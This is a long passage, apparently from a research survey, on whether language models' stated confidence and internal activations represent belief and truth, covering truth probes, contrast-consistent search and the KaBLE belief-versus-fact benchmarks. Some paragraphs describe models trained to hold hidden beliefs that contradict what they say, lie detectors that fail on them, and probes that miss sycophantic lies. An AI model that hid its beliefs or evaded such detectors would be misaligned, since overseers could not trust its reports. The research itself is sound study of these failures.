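The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they would bet on it, which treats strength of belief as readiness to act. A man willing to bet his house that Kalai's birthday is 15 June would have a strong belief by this measure, even though it is false. If a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, the number resembles Ramsey's measure. "15 June, 80% sure" could then be a fair report of the model's own state even if it is a poor guide to the date.

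The number can be a report of belief even if the gap in the residual analysis remains. If ratings and decisions share a mistaken estimate of correctness, the number is a bad forecast but a sincere one, so it still reports a belief. The effect of the warning also fits this reading. Willingness to speak should vary with the stakes, as it did for the host with the half-remembered curry, while strength of belief should not. The models gave their ratings before any mention of consequences, and the ratings predicted the decision both with and without the warning.

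However, the evidence covers only a limited kind of belief, because each model made one decision about an answer that was still displayed. A belief about Kalai's birthday would also have to stay the same when the question was reworded and be reflected in the model's answers about his star sign, but these experiments tested neither.

There is also evidence that the number can track correctness better than the table suggests. Gemma 3's phrases reached an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA but only 0.56 on SimpleQA, so part of the weakness comes from using very hard questions. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions. The phrases predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where he could measure token probability. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, the phrases reached 0.70 and token probability 0.54. The comparison partly disadvantages token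 probability, which is hard to interpret once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the phrases still predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, so reasoning improved the number, but it still reflected commitment more than correctness.

In DeepSeek, a long chain of reasoning before the answer made the stated score much more informative, even on simple factual questions that don't normally need reasoning. One explanation is that reasoning brings up alternative answers, and the model bases its score on how they compare. A second model that saw only the written reasoning could reconstruct very similar scores. If this explanation is right, the score can be useful even if the model has no private access to its own state.

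Kumaran and colleagues consider their evidence for a stored confidence signal consistent with some introspective awareness, but they leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense. Their interventions show where the signal is stored and that it affects the stated confidence, but not whether the model is evaluating itself or only the answer. As with P(True), a model could judge how well an answer fits a question without knowing anything about itself. In these experiments, Gemma read its earlier answer as text in a prompt. Testing for introspection would require giving Gemma another model's answers in the same format and checking whether the signal after the newline carries more information about Gemma's own answers.

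## Whether a model's internal states mark statements as true

Some researchers look for a consistent difference between a model's activations when it reads true statements and when it reads false ones. Such a difference could let them check whether the model represents "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June" as true without asking it. That would help when a model repeats a misconception, or writes something false although it has the right answer stored. Several groups have reported such a difference since 2022, but critics reply that it may reflect something that tends to accompany truth, rather than truth itself.

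### Training a truth probe

The standard method uses labelled examples:

1. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam".
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations in one layer at its last token, which can draw on the whole statement.
3. They fit a probe that turns these activations into a probability of being true. The simplest kind computes σ(w·x), where x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights. The weights define a direction, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probability.
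4. They test the probe on new statements, preferably about another subject.

The probe is given the model's activations, not the text, so it can succeed only if the activations contain something that correlates with truth. But it can succeed by using any property that separates the true training statements from the false ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels also restrict the method to statements that people can judge correctly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with the logical rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. They called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

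For each yes/no question, CCS records the activations for two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

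L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. To answer the question, CCS averages the two estimates for "Yes", 0.8 and 1 − 0.3, and gets 0.75. Other pairs give these losses:

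| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so no probe's accuracy could fall below 50%.

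Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This did not mislead most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, as expected if CCS detects something that the misleading prompt didn't change. On GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots, CCS was right just 61.7% of the time.

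### A direction that changes the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to using labels, with much simpler statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger. They swapped activations between prompts in Meta's LLaMA-2 models and found that information about the whole statement collected at its final word and full stop, much as Gemma's confidence signal collected at the newline after an answer.

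Their preferred probe subtracts the average activations of the false statements from the average activations of the true ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the statements about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

The probes might have been detecting probable text rather than truth. Negated statements can test this, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish probable from improbable text, and it did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on sets like these. So the models represent something relevant to truth beyond how plausible the text is.

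They then tested whether shifting the model's activations along the direction changes its answers. Each prompt gave a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A direction from ordinary logistic regression on the same statements scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about equally well. An accurate probe may therefore miss what the model uses to produce its answers.

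The intervention was less specific to truth than these figures suggest, because the direction for probable text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and probability nearly coincide for the Spanish words used in the test, but they list the result among their open questions.

### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt CCS and an earlier kind of labelled probe, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, for LLaMA 30B and tested both. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, seemed to work at first. When trained on several subjects and tested on another, they correctly classified 69% to 97% of statements, depending on the subject and layer.

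Levinstein and Herrmann then turned statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were 37% to 41% accurate on negated scientific facts. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes had learned something whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. This may be how closely the words are associated, a possibility that Marks and Tegmark discuss. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together whether or not the sentence is negated.

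CCS did no better, scoring 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had learned which sentence in each pair contained a negation. In the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.968 and sentences with one an average of 0.035. These averages are close to the perfect solution in the table above, even though they are unrelated to whether the sentences are true.

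*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addresses the negation problem with two directions, one that marks truth in all sentences and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". The paper's classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traces both directions through all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that it ranked almost every false one above every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements. The two directions thus seem to reflect a stage in the model's processing, after it has encoded the words but before it has encoded what the sentence claims. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of 60, so reading too early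 a layer can't explain their probes' failures. Their older model or more flexible probes may explain them.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that CCS has problems beyond negation. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as being about animals, a probe can reach zero loss by outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property and the reverse for the rest. The loss is zero because each pair adds up to 1 and every probability is 0 or 1. The proof shows only that such probes can exist. Whether training finds one depends on which properties stand out in the activations.

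The researchers therefore added other conspicuous properties to the prompts. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended half the prompts with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, many CCS probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert everyone agrees with and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and no longer predicted whether the review was positive or negative.

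In another experiment, the task was to choose a text's topic. Worked examples showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but she gave no opinion on the text in question. For texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer she would give, while doing relatively well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

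These experiments don't establish that Chinchilla represents Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the second experiment might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. The objection to CCS applies either way. Even if a method avoids such crude matches, the model may have features for what various people believe, because these help it predict what they write. Each person's beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own.

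Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. Their weakness is where the labels come from.

### Four things a direction could mark

The statement "The earth orbits the sun" is true. A well-trained model presumably takes it to be true, most people would say it, and most texts that mention the subject imply it. A probe trained on such statements could be tracking any of these four properties, and it would score equally well in each case.

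Of the things a direction in the model's internal states might mark, truth itself is the least likely for statements outside the model's knowledge. A direction that marked truth everywhere would pick out Kalai's real birthday from 365 dates, but a model that never learned the date has no information to do this with. If the direction marks what the model takes to be true, the model's own mistakes should be marked as true. If it marks common opinion, popular misconceptions should be marked as true even when the model has learned that they are false. If it marks what the preceding text implies, the marking of a statement should change when that text changes.

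Testing whether a model's internal states track truth or a property that usually accompanies it requires statements that have one but not the other, but researchers also need labels that nobody disputes. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a model could track instead of truth without ordinary test sets revealing it, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". One of the sets they used contains the statement that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but at best debatable. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't use their statements to distinguish truth from common belief.

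Dropping the labels doesn't solve this. A marker for statements that are both true and commonly believed would satisfy the rule behind CCS just as well as a marker for truth, because the probability that a statement is both and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

### When a representation counts as a belief

The same two philosophers later set out what a marker would need in order to count as a belief. The betting test from Frank Ramsey is of little use here, because nobody can pay a language model and it may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose four conditions on the internal representation:

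1. Accuracy. Beliefs read from the model should mostly be true on subjects where it ought to know the facts. Someone interpreting an unknown language would likewise start with whether there are chairs in the room and leave monetary policy for later. If the beliefs were mostly false, they couldn't help to explain why the model performs well.
2. Coherence. A statement and its negation should get opposite values, rewording should change nothing, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
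3. Uniformity. The same way of reading the activations should work across subjects. Without this, nobody could apply it where the answers are unknown.
4. Use. The model should draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it produces its output.

All four come in degrees. The negation tests show why accuracy isn't enough by itself, and CCS shows the same for coherence. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why use matters with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A nephew who reverses every tip will forecast very well, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or trade on them. A probe could likewise extract accurate predictions from a model's internal states that the model itself neither believes nor uses.

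Use is also the hardest condition to test. True beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to inform or to deceive, so better performance alone doesn't show how the model uses them. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain, then pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is a start, but it only changed whether the models labelled statements TRUE or FALSE, which falls far short of changing their advice.

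### How far the directions generalise

A model trained to predict text might represent truth because doing so improves its predictions. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later, it learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its internal states, which helped it predict what came next. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models fitted this pattern. If truth directions arise this way, they may partly indicate whether the current text is generally reliable, which is close to the fourth reading above.

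Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that consistency depended on how capable the model was.

Probes can also do worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which the model can check without counting. On lists of five cities, this probe reached an AUROC of only 0.57, although one trained on those lists reached 0.82. Probes did poorly on sums with two or three operations too. This could be partly because the model got the sums wrong, since the labels are based on the correct answers and not the model's. The study didn't compare the probes with the model's answers.

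Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular in many layers. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts about cities when the question was included. The question may make the model evaluate all statements in the same way. But the probe then reads the activations just before the model answers, so it may be detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no".

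Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both a general truth direction and more specific ones. Their probes transferred well across most of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies where the prompt reverses the expectation of honesty. Training on every kind together restored good performance, so a general direction exists, though a probe trained on one kind may not find it. Post-training moved the model's representation of sycophantic lies further from those of the other kinds.

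A lie detector has to track what the model takes to be true, so testing one requires models whose beliefs researchers know. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told models to lie, detectors based on activations or token probabilities had worked better on more capable models. These detectors all did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

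### Probes for a model's own errors

Poulis and colleagues distinguish probes that assess statements a model reads from probes that assess answers it writes. *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2025), uses the second kind, which is appealing because a model's activations might reveal an error that isn't apparent from its answer.

If a model's internal states mark what the model takes to be true, they would be of little use for catching its errors, because a false statement it believed would also be marked as true. That fits Cheang and colleagues' difficulty in detecting errors driven by a familiar name, and the weakness of Kumaran's correctness probes on Gemma. Even when a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model may not have known that its answer was wrong. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes were often better calibrated than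 the model's outputs when those outputs were uncertain. In such cases the probe may just be making better use of weak evidence.

### Internal verdicts under conflicting evidence

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, examined the fourth reading by giving a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, sources that disagree. They used the Jacobian lens rather than a trained probe. The lens converts activations from the middle of the network into probabilities for the words those activations make the model more likely to produce. They added up the probabilities for three lists: words of support such as "true", words of refutation such as "false", and hedges such as "unclear".

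Each of three conditions had 20 prompts. In one, an authoritative source asserted a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended "Therefore, the claim that ... is". In another, the user stated a popular myth as a belief and the prompt ended "the answer to whether ... is". The third asked for a plain fact. The first results looked dramatic:

- Under conflict, words of refutation were thousands of times more probable than with plain facts.
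- That probability fell again in later layers, as if the model had reached a verdict and then suppressed it.
- With mistaken users, hedges far outweighed refutation.

But the prompts also differed in grammar, and all three findings were largely products of the template. "The claim is" leads naturally to a word like "false", "the answer to whether" to "depends", and a question about a country's currency to a noun. In a second round, the wording stayed the same and the content changed. When the weaker source agreed with the stronger one, words of refutation were still hundreds to thousands of times more probable than with plain facts. Hedging was the same for true beliefs as for myths. When the model continued the conflict prompts, it stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it wasn't suppressing one.

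Comparing the two lists of words still distinguished conflicts from agreements. The measure was B = log₁₀ F − log₁₀ T, where F is the total probability of the refuting words and T that of the supporting words. When the grammar makes both kinds of word more likely, the effect largely cancels out. In layer 25, B averaged +1.72 when the sources conflicted, which corresponds to refuting words being about 50 times as probable as supporting ones. It averaged −1.58 when the sources agreed, which corresponds to supporting words being about 40 times as probable as refuting ones. The sign of B correctly identified 18 of the 20 conflicts and 17 of the 20 agreements.

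The disputed claims were true, so this verdict matched neither the truth nor the better source. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues say that the model gives too much weight to the source mentioned last. But in their prompts the denial always came from that source, so the presence of a denial could also explain the result. They also changed nothing inside the model, and the lens shows only what the model is disposed to output, so the "internal verdict" is something like a preview of its next words.

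In the prompts about users' beliefs, which contained no competing source, B was higher for myths than for true beliefs in every layer analysed, and the ratio of refutation to support was roughly 4 to 10 times as high. Even with the same sentence frame, this small model's internal states differed somewhat depending on whether the user was wrong or right.

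## Telling what a user believes from what is true

A model can recognise that a statement is false and still be wrong about whether someone believes it. If a student tells a tutoring program that she believes humans use only 10% of their brains, the program has to identify the claim as a myth and recognise that she believes it in order to help her. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation (KaBLE), a benchmark that tests these two abilities separately. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covers 24 models. KaBLE tests how models handle beliefs that people state to them, not whether a model's own assertions fit its own beliefs.

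### Thirteen questions about each statement

The researchers started with 1,000 statements in ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half are facts taken from sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the other half are versions altered to be false. In one false statement, Pope Urban III (actually Urban II) calls the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist (actually Muslim) rule. The researchers put each statement into 13 question templates, making 13,000 questions, and the model answers each one with "Yes", "No" or "Undeterminable".

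The table shows the main types, with p standing for the statement, such as the one about the Crusade.

| Type | Question | Accepted if p is true | Accepted if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is it true that p? | Yes | No, Undeterminable |
| Verification of a stated belief | I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No, Undeterminable |
| Confirmation of a first-person belief | I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
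| Confirmation of another's belief | James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| Nested knowledge | James knows that Mary knows that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No fixed answer |

In the confirmation questions, the right answer is "Yes" even for the belief about the Buddhist crusade. The user has just stated that belief, so the model should confirm that the user holds it, but it doesn't have to agree.

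GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true first-person beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones, according to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025). The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs but only 14.4% of the false ones.

Ignorance of the facts can't explain this failure. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the publisher's press release, gives averages for older models and newer ones (GPT-4o and later). When asked directly whether a false statement was true, the newer models were right 91.5% of the time and the older ones 71.5%. But the newer models improved little on beliefs. They were 34.3% less likely to confirm a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models.

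The same models did much better when the belief was someone else's. Newer models confirmed 95% of the false beliefs attributed to James or Mary, but only 62.6% of those the user stated in the first person. A model that couldn't separate belief from truth should have done badly on the beliefs attributed to James or Mary too.

Small changes in wording also mattered. In the original study, Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 94.2% of false first-person beliefs, so the weakness was slight in at least one model. Its score fell to 63.6% when the question became "Do I really believe that p?" The word "really" invites doubt about whether the speaker is sincere, but answering "Undeterminable" out of caution would not have lowered the score, because KaBLE accepts that answer as well as "Yes" on this question.

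### Confirming a belief and correcting it

Some press accounts described a different failure. The summary at the top of *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, on the science news portal Scimex, claims that all the models failed to correct users' false beliefs. The publisher's release, directly below it, says that the models corrected users instead of acknowledging users' beliefs. Science Media Centre Spain's headline, *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, could refer to either failure.

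The two tests reward opposite behaviour. A model that corrected every false statement but did nothing else would score badly on KaBLE's confirmation questions, while a sycophantic model that answered "Yes" to everything would get them all right. Scores on these questions therefore don't show whether a model will resist misinformation.

In ordinary conversation, a model can tell the student both that she evidently believes the 10% figure and that it is a myth, but KaBLE's format allows it to choose only one of three options. James Zou, the senior researcher, gives a more natural example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT he believes people use 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. By his account, the model asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth, but doesn't give the figure he stated. This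 is closer to the failure that would trouble a tutor or a doctor, although it is only an anecdote.

### What "know" adds

"Know" is a factive verb: "Mary knows that p" can be true only if p is true, whereas "Mary believes that p" can be true even if p is false. If James knows that Mary knows that p, then Mary knows that p, and so p is true. It is less clear whether James knows that p, since he would also have to infer it from what he knows about Mary. KaBLE therefore accepts both "Yes" and "Undeterminable" as answers to whether James knows that p.

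If p is false, nobody can know it, so "I know that p" must be false too. KaBLE has no fixed answer here, because a model could reasonably accept the user's premise or reject it. A model that understood "know" should at least notice the conflict, but Dolan reports that the models rarely did. They tried to verify the statement, or rejected it without saying that nobody can know a falsehood. Some models, including Gemini 2 Flash, did well on nested knowledge ("James knows that Mary knows that p"), but even correct answers came with inconsistent reasoning. A model sometimes relied on the fact that knowledge implies truth and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant.

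According to Suzgun and colleagues' leaderboard, adding "I know that p" before the question raised accuracy on true statements from 85.7% to 92.1%. They see this as over-reliance on surface cues. But "I know that p" implies p, so a model that understood "know" would also improve. A model that applied the implication every time would have scored close to 100%, so the result is as consistent with a partial understanding of "know" as with reliance on surface cues.

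The words "thinks" and "believes" can suggest that a belief is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on stories about what characters know, and found that both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the text used "thinks". Similarly, a user who says "I believe" rather than "I know" may seem to want the claim checked.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

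If the problem lies in how models interpret the question, the user's choice of expression should affect their accuracy. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated KaBLE's first-person confirmation test with 18 expressions in place of "believe", on ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each expression, they computed the gap, defined as accuracy on true statements minus accuracy on false ones.

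Averaged over the models, the gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 50 for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". It was −14 points for "seriously doubt", meaning the models were less likely to confirm that a user doubted a statement when the statement was true than when it was false.

The two largest gaps, for "remember" and "certain", may overstate the weakness. "Remember that", like "know", normally implies that what follows is true. Urban III didn't call the First Crusade, so someone who says "I vaguely remember that Urban III called the First Crusade" doesn't strictly remember it, and "No" is a defensible answer. "Certain" can also have a stricter sense that requires knowledge. "Believe" has no such implication, so its 28-point gap is a cleaner measure of the weakness.

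In the five largest models, accuracy was at least 73% whenever users said they were 0% to 80% confident in a statement. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false statements but changed by less than 5 points on true ones. Claiming complete confidence apparently prompted the models to check whether the statement was true.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of beliefs that each model confirmed when the user said "I believe". The last column gives the model's score on false beliefs when Nguyen and Salim told it not to check facts.

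| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

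Llama 3.3 70B's 93% is close to the 94.2% in the original study. Newer models aren't necessarily better. Three of the four Qwen 3.5 models, released in 2026, confirmed about a third or fewer of the false beliefs, while the older Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97%. Moving "Yes" to a different position among the options changed some scores by up to 19 points. But accuracy never collapsed, and every model did better on true beliefs than on false ones, so a preference for the first option can't explain that difference.

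### Task confusion

Nguyen and Salim attribute the error to task confusion, in which the model answers whether a statement is true when asked whether the user believes it. For example, when given the false statement about the Crusade, Gemma 3 12B described the question as being about whether the statement was true, pointed out the wrong pope and the Buddhists, and answered "No".

To see how common this was, they had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classify 9,000 of the written chains of reasoning by their main strategy. About 43% were fact-checks. On false statements, answers that followed a fact-check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This difference alone doesn't show that fact-checking caused the wrong answers, because some prompts may encourage both.

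They therefore added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives average accuracy on false statements. The first row is the average for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive belief verbs | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
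| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

All three instructions also reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief. This reminder can't account for most of the effect, because accuracy fell when the instruction also required the model to check facts, rose only modestly when it allowed checking, and rose much more when it forbade checking.

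When told not to fact-check, the models confirmed 94.5% of true beliefs and 80.7% of false ones for the positive belief verbs. The instruction reduced the gap from 38 points to about 14 but did not close it. Either some models ignored the instruction, or something else also makes them less likely to confirm false beliefs.

The results for "seriously doubt" suggest that the diagnosis needs refining. A model that simply reported whether the statement was true would answer "Yes" to "Do I seriously doubt that p?" whenever p was true. That answer counts as correct, so accuracy would be higher on true statements, but it was lower. This makes more sense if models often judge whether the user's doubt is justified, answering "No" when the user doubts a truth and "Yes" when the user doubts a falsehood. That can't explain every result, because requiring a fact-check also lowered accuracy on doubts about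 false statements. Some models probably judged whether the doubt was justified, while others judged whether the statement was true.

### Attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for a cause inside the models by measuring how much of the attention at the prompt's last token went to the user's claim. On questions about false beliefs, this share was higher when the model then answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten models, even after controlling for the claim's length.

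Attention to the claim could be a result of fact-checking instead of its cause. To test this, the researchers subtracted a constant from the attention scores linking the response to the claim while the model wrote its response. In Llama 3.1 8B the constant was 2, which cut the weight of each claim token to about 14% of its former value relative to the rest of the text. The model then confirmed 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%. Its accuracy at recognising false statements fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not just become more likely to answer "Yes".

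The effect hardly generalised. Averaged over true and false beliefs, accuracy rose by 8.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B, changed by about a point or less in eight of the other models, and fell by 2.4 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Some models had little room to improve, but three of the Qwen models started between 58% and 65% and stayed there. The intervention may have been too narrow, because other tokens in the prompt could still attend to the claim and pass its content on to the response, much as Gemma's confidence signal seems to have travelled through intermediate tokens. The experiment shows that direct attention to the claim matters in one model, but it doesn't identify the cause in the others.

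### Missing ability, wrong default or ambiguous question

The phrasing study makes a general lack of ability unlikely. When told not to check facts, nine of the ten models confirmed at least 87% of false beliefs stated with "believe", and the models tested in KaBLE handled James's beliefs well. Only Llama 3.2 3B seems to lack the ability, since it confirmed just 41% of true beliefs. The original title's claim that models "cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact" is fair about their reliability but misleading about their ability. Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, called the result a structural weakness that depends on how an assertion is worded. The dependence on wording is well supported, but the weakness looks more like a mistaken habit of checking facts by default, since an instruction not to do so largely removes it.

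Part of the error comes from the question itself. Someone who has just stated a belief has no need to ask whether they hold it, so a cooperative listener is likely to take the question to mean "Am I right?" "Does James believe that p?" is an ordinary comprehension question, so a listener has no reason to reinterpret it. This would explain much of the difference in results between first-person and third-person beliefs. The false statements make the question even odder, because hardly anyone believes, for example, that there was a crusade against Buddhists. Testing people on the same items would show how much of the error comes from the question.

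Ambiguity only partly excuses the errors, since the literal question has one correct answer, which Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B nearly always gave. The default also matters in practice, because people using a model to take notes or record a patient's account won't think to tell it not to fact-check. Nguyen and Salim point out that making that instruction permanent could also suppress corrections that users need.

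Studies of models' internals suggest that models use partly separate machinery to report what someone believes and what is true. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave models prompts in which James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asked either where it really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, a small model trained only to predict text, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34% but left accuracy on the facts at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) also found that models route questions about a character's beliefs separately from questions about reality. They treat a question with neither cue as one about reality, which would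 favour fact-checking whenever the question is unclear.

Whether the strongest current models have the same default is an open question. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, and no KaBLE scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to have been published. The nearest substitute is another test by Wang and colleagues, inspired by KaBLE, on closed models that had first shown they knew the relevant facts:

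| Model | States the fact despite a conflicting belief | Reports the stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.6% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 69.3% |

Someone's false belief almost never affected these models' answers about the facts, but when the question was about the belief, they often gave the fact instead, the same kind of error as in KaBLE. The size of the effect is doubtful, however. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a far weaker model, reported the belief 99.8% of the time. Its test compared the probabilities of two completions, whereas the closed models answered multiple-choice questions, so the format may account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues also give one score per model, without separating first-person from third-person beliefs, and an AI system designed and ran the experiments.

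Frontier models have improved considerably at a harder task, keeping track of what different people know. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief tracking* uses a benchmark with a strict score, which requires a model to get every variant of a question right. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. The benchmark doesn't include a user's own false beliefs, so a model could do well on it and still correct the student when she asks what she believes.

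## Moore's paradox as a test of assertion and belief

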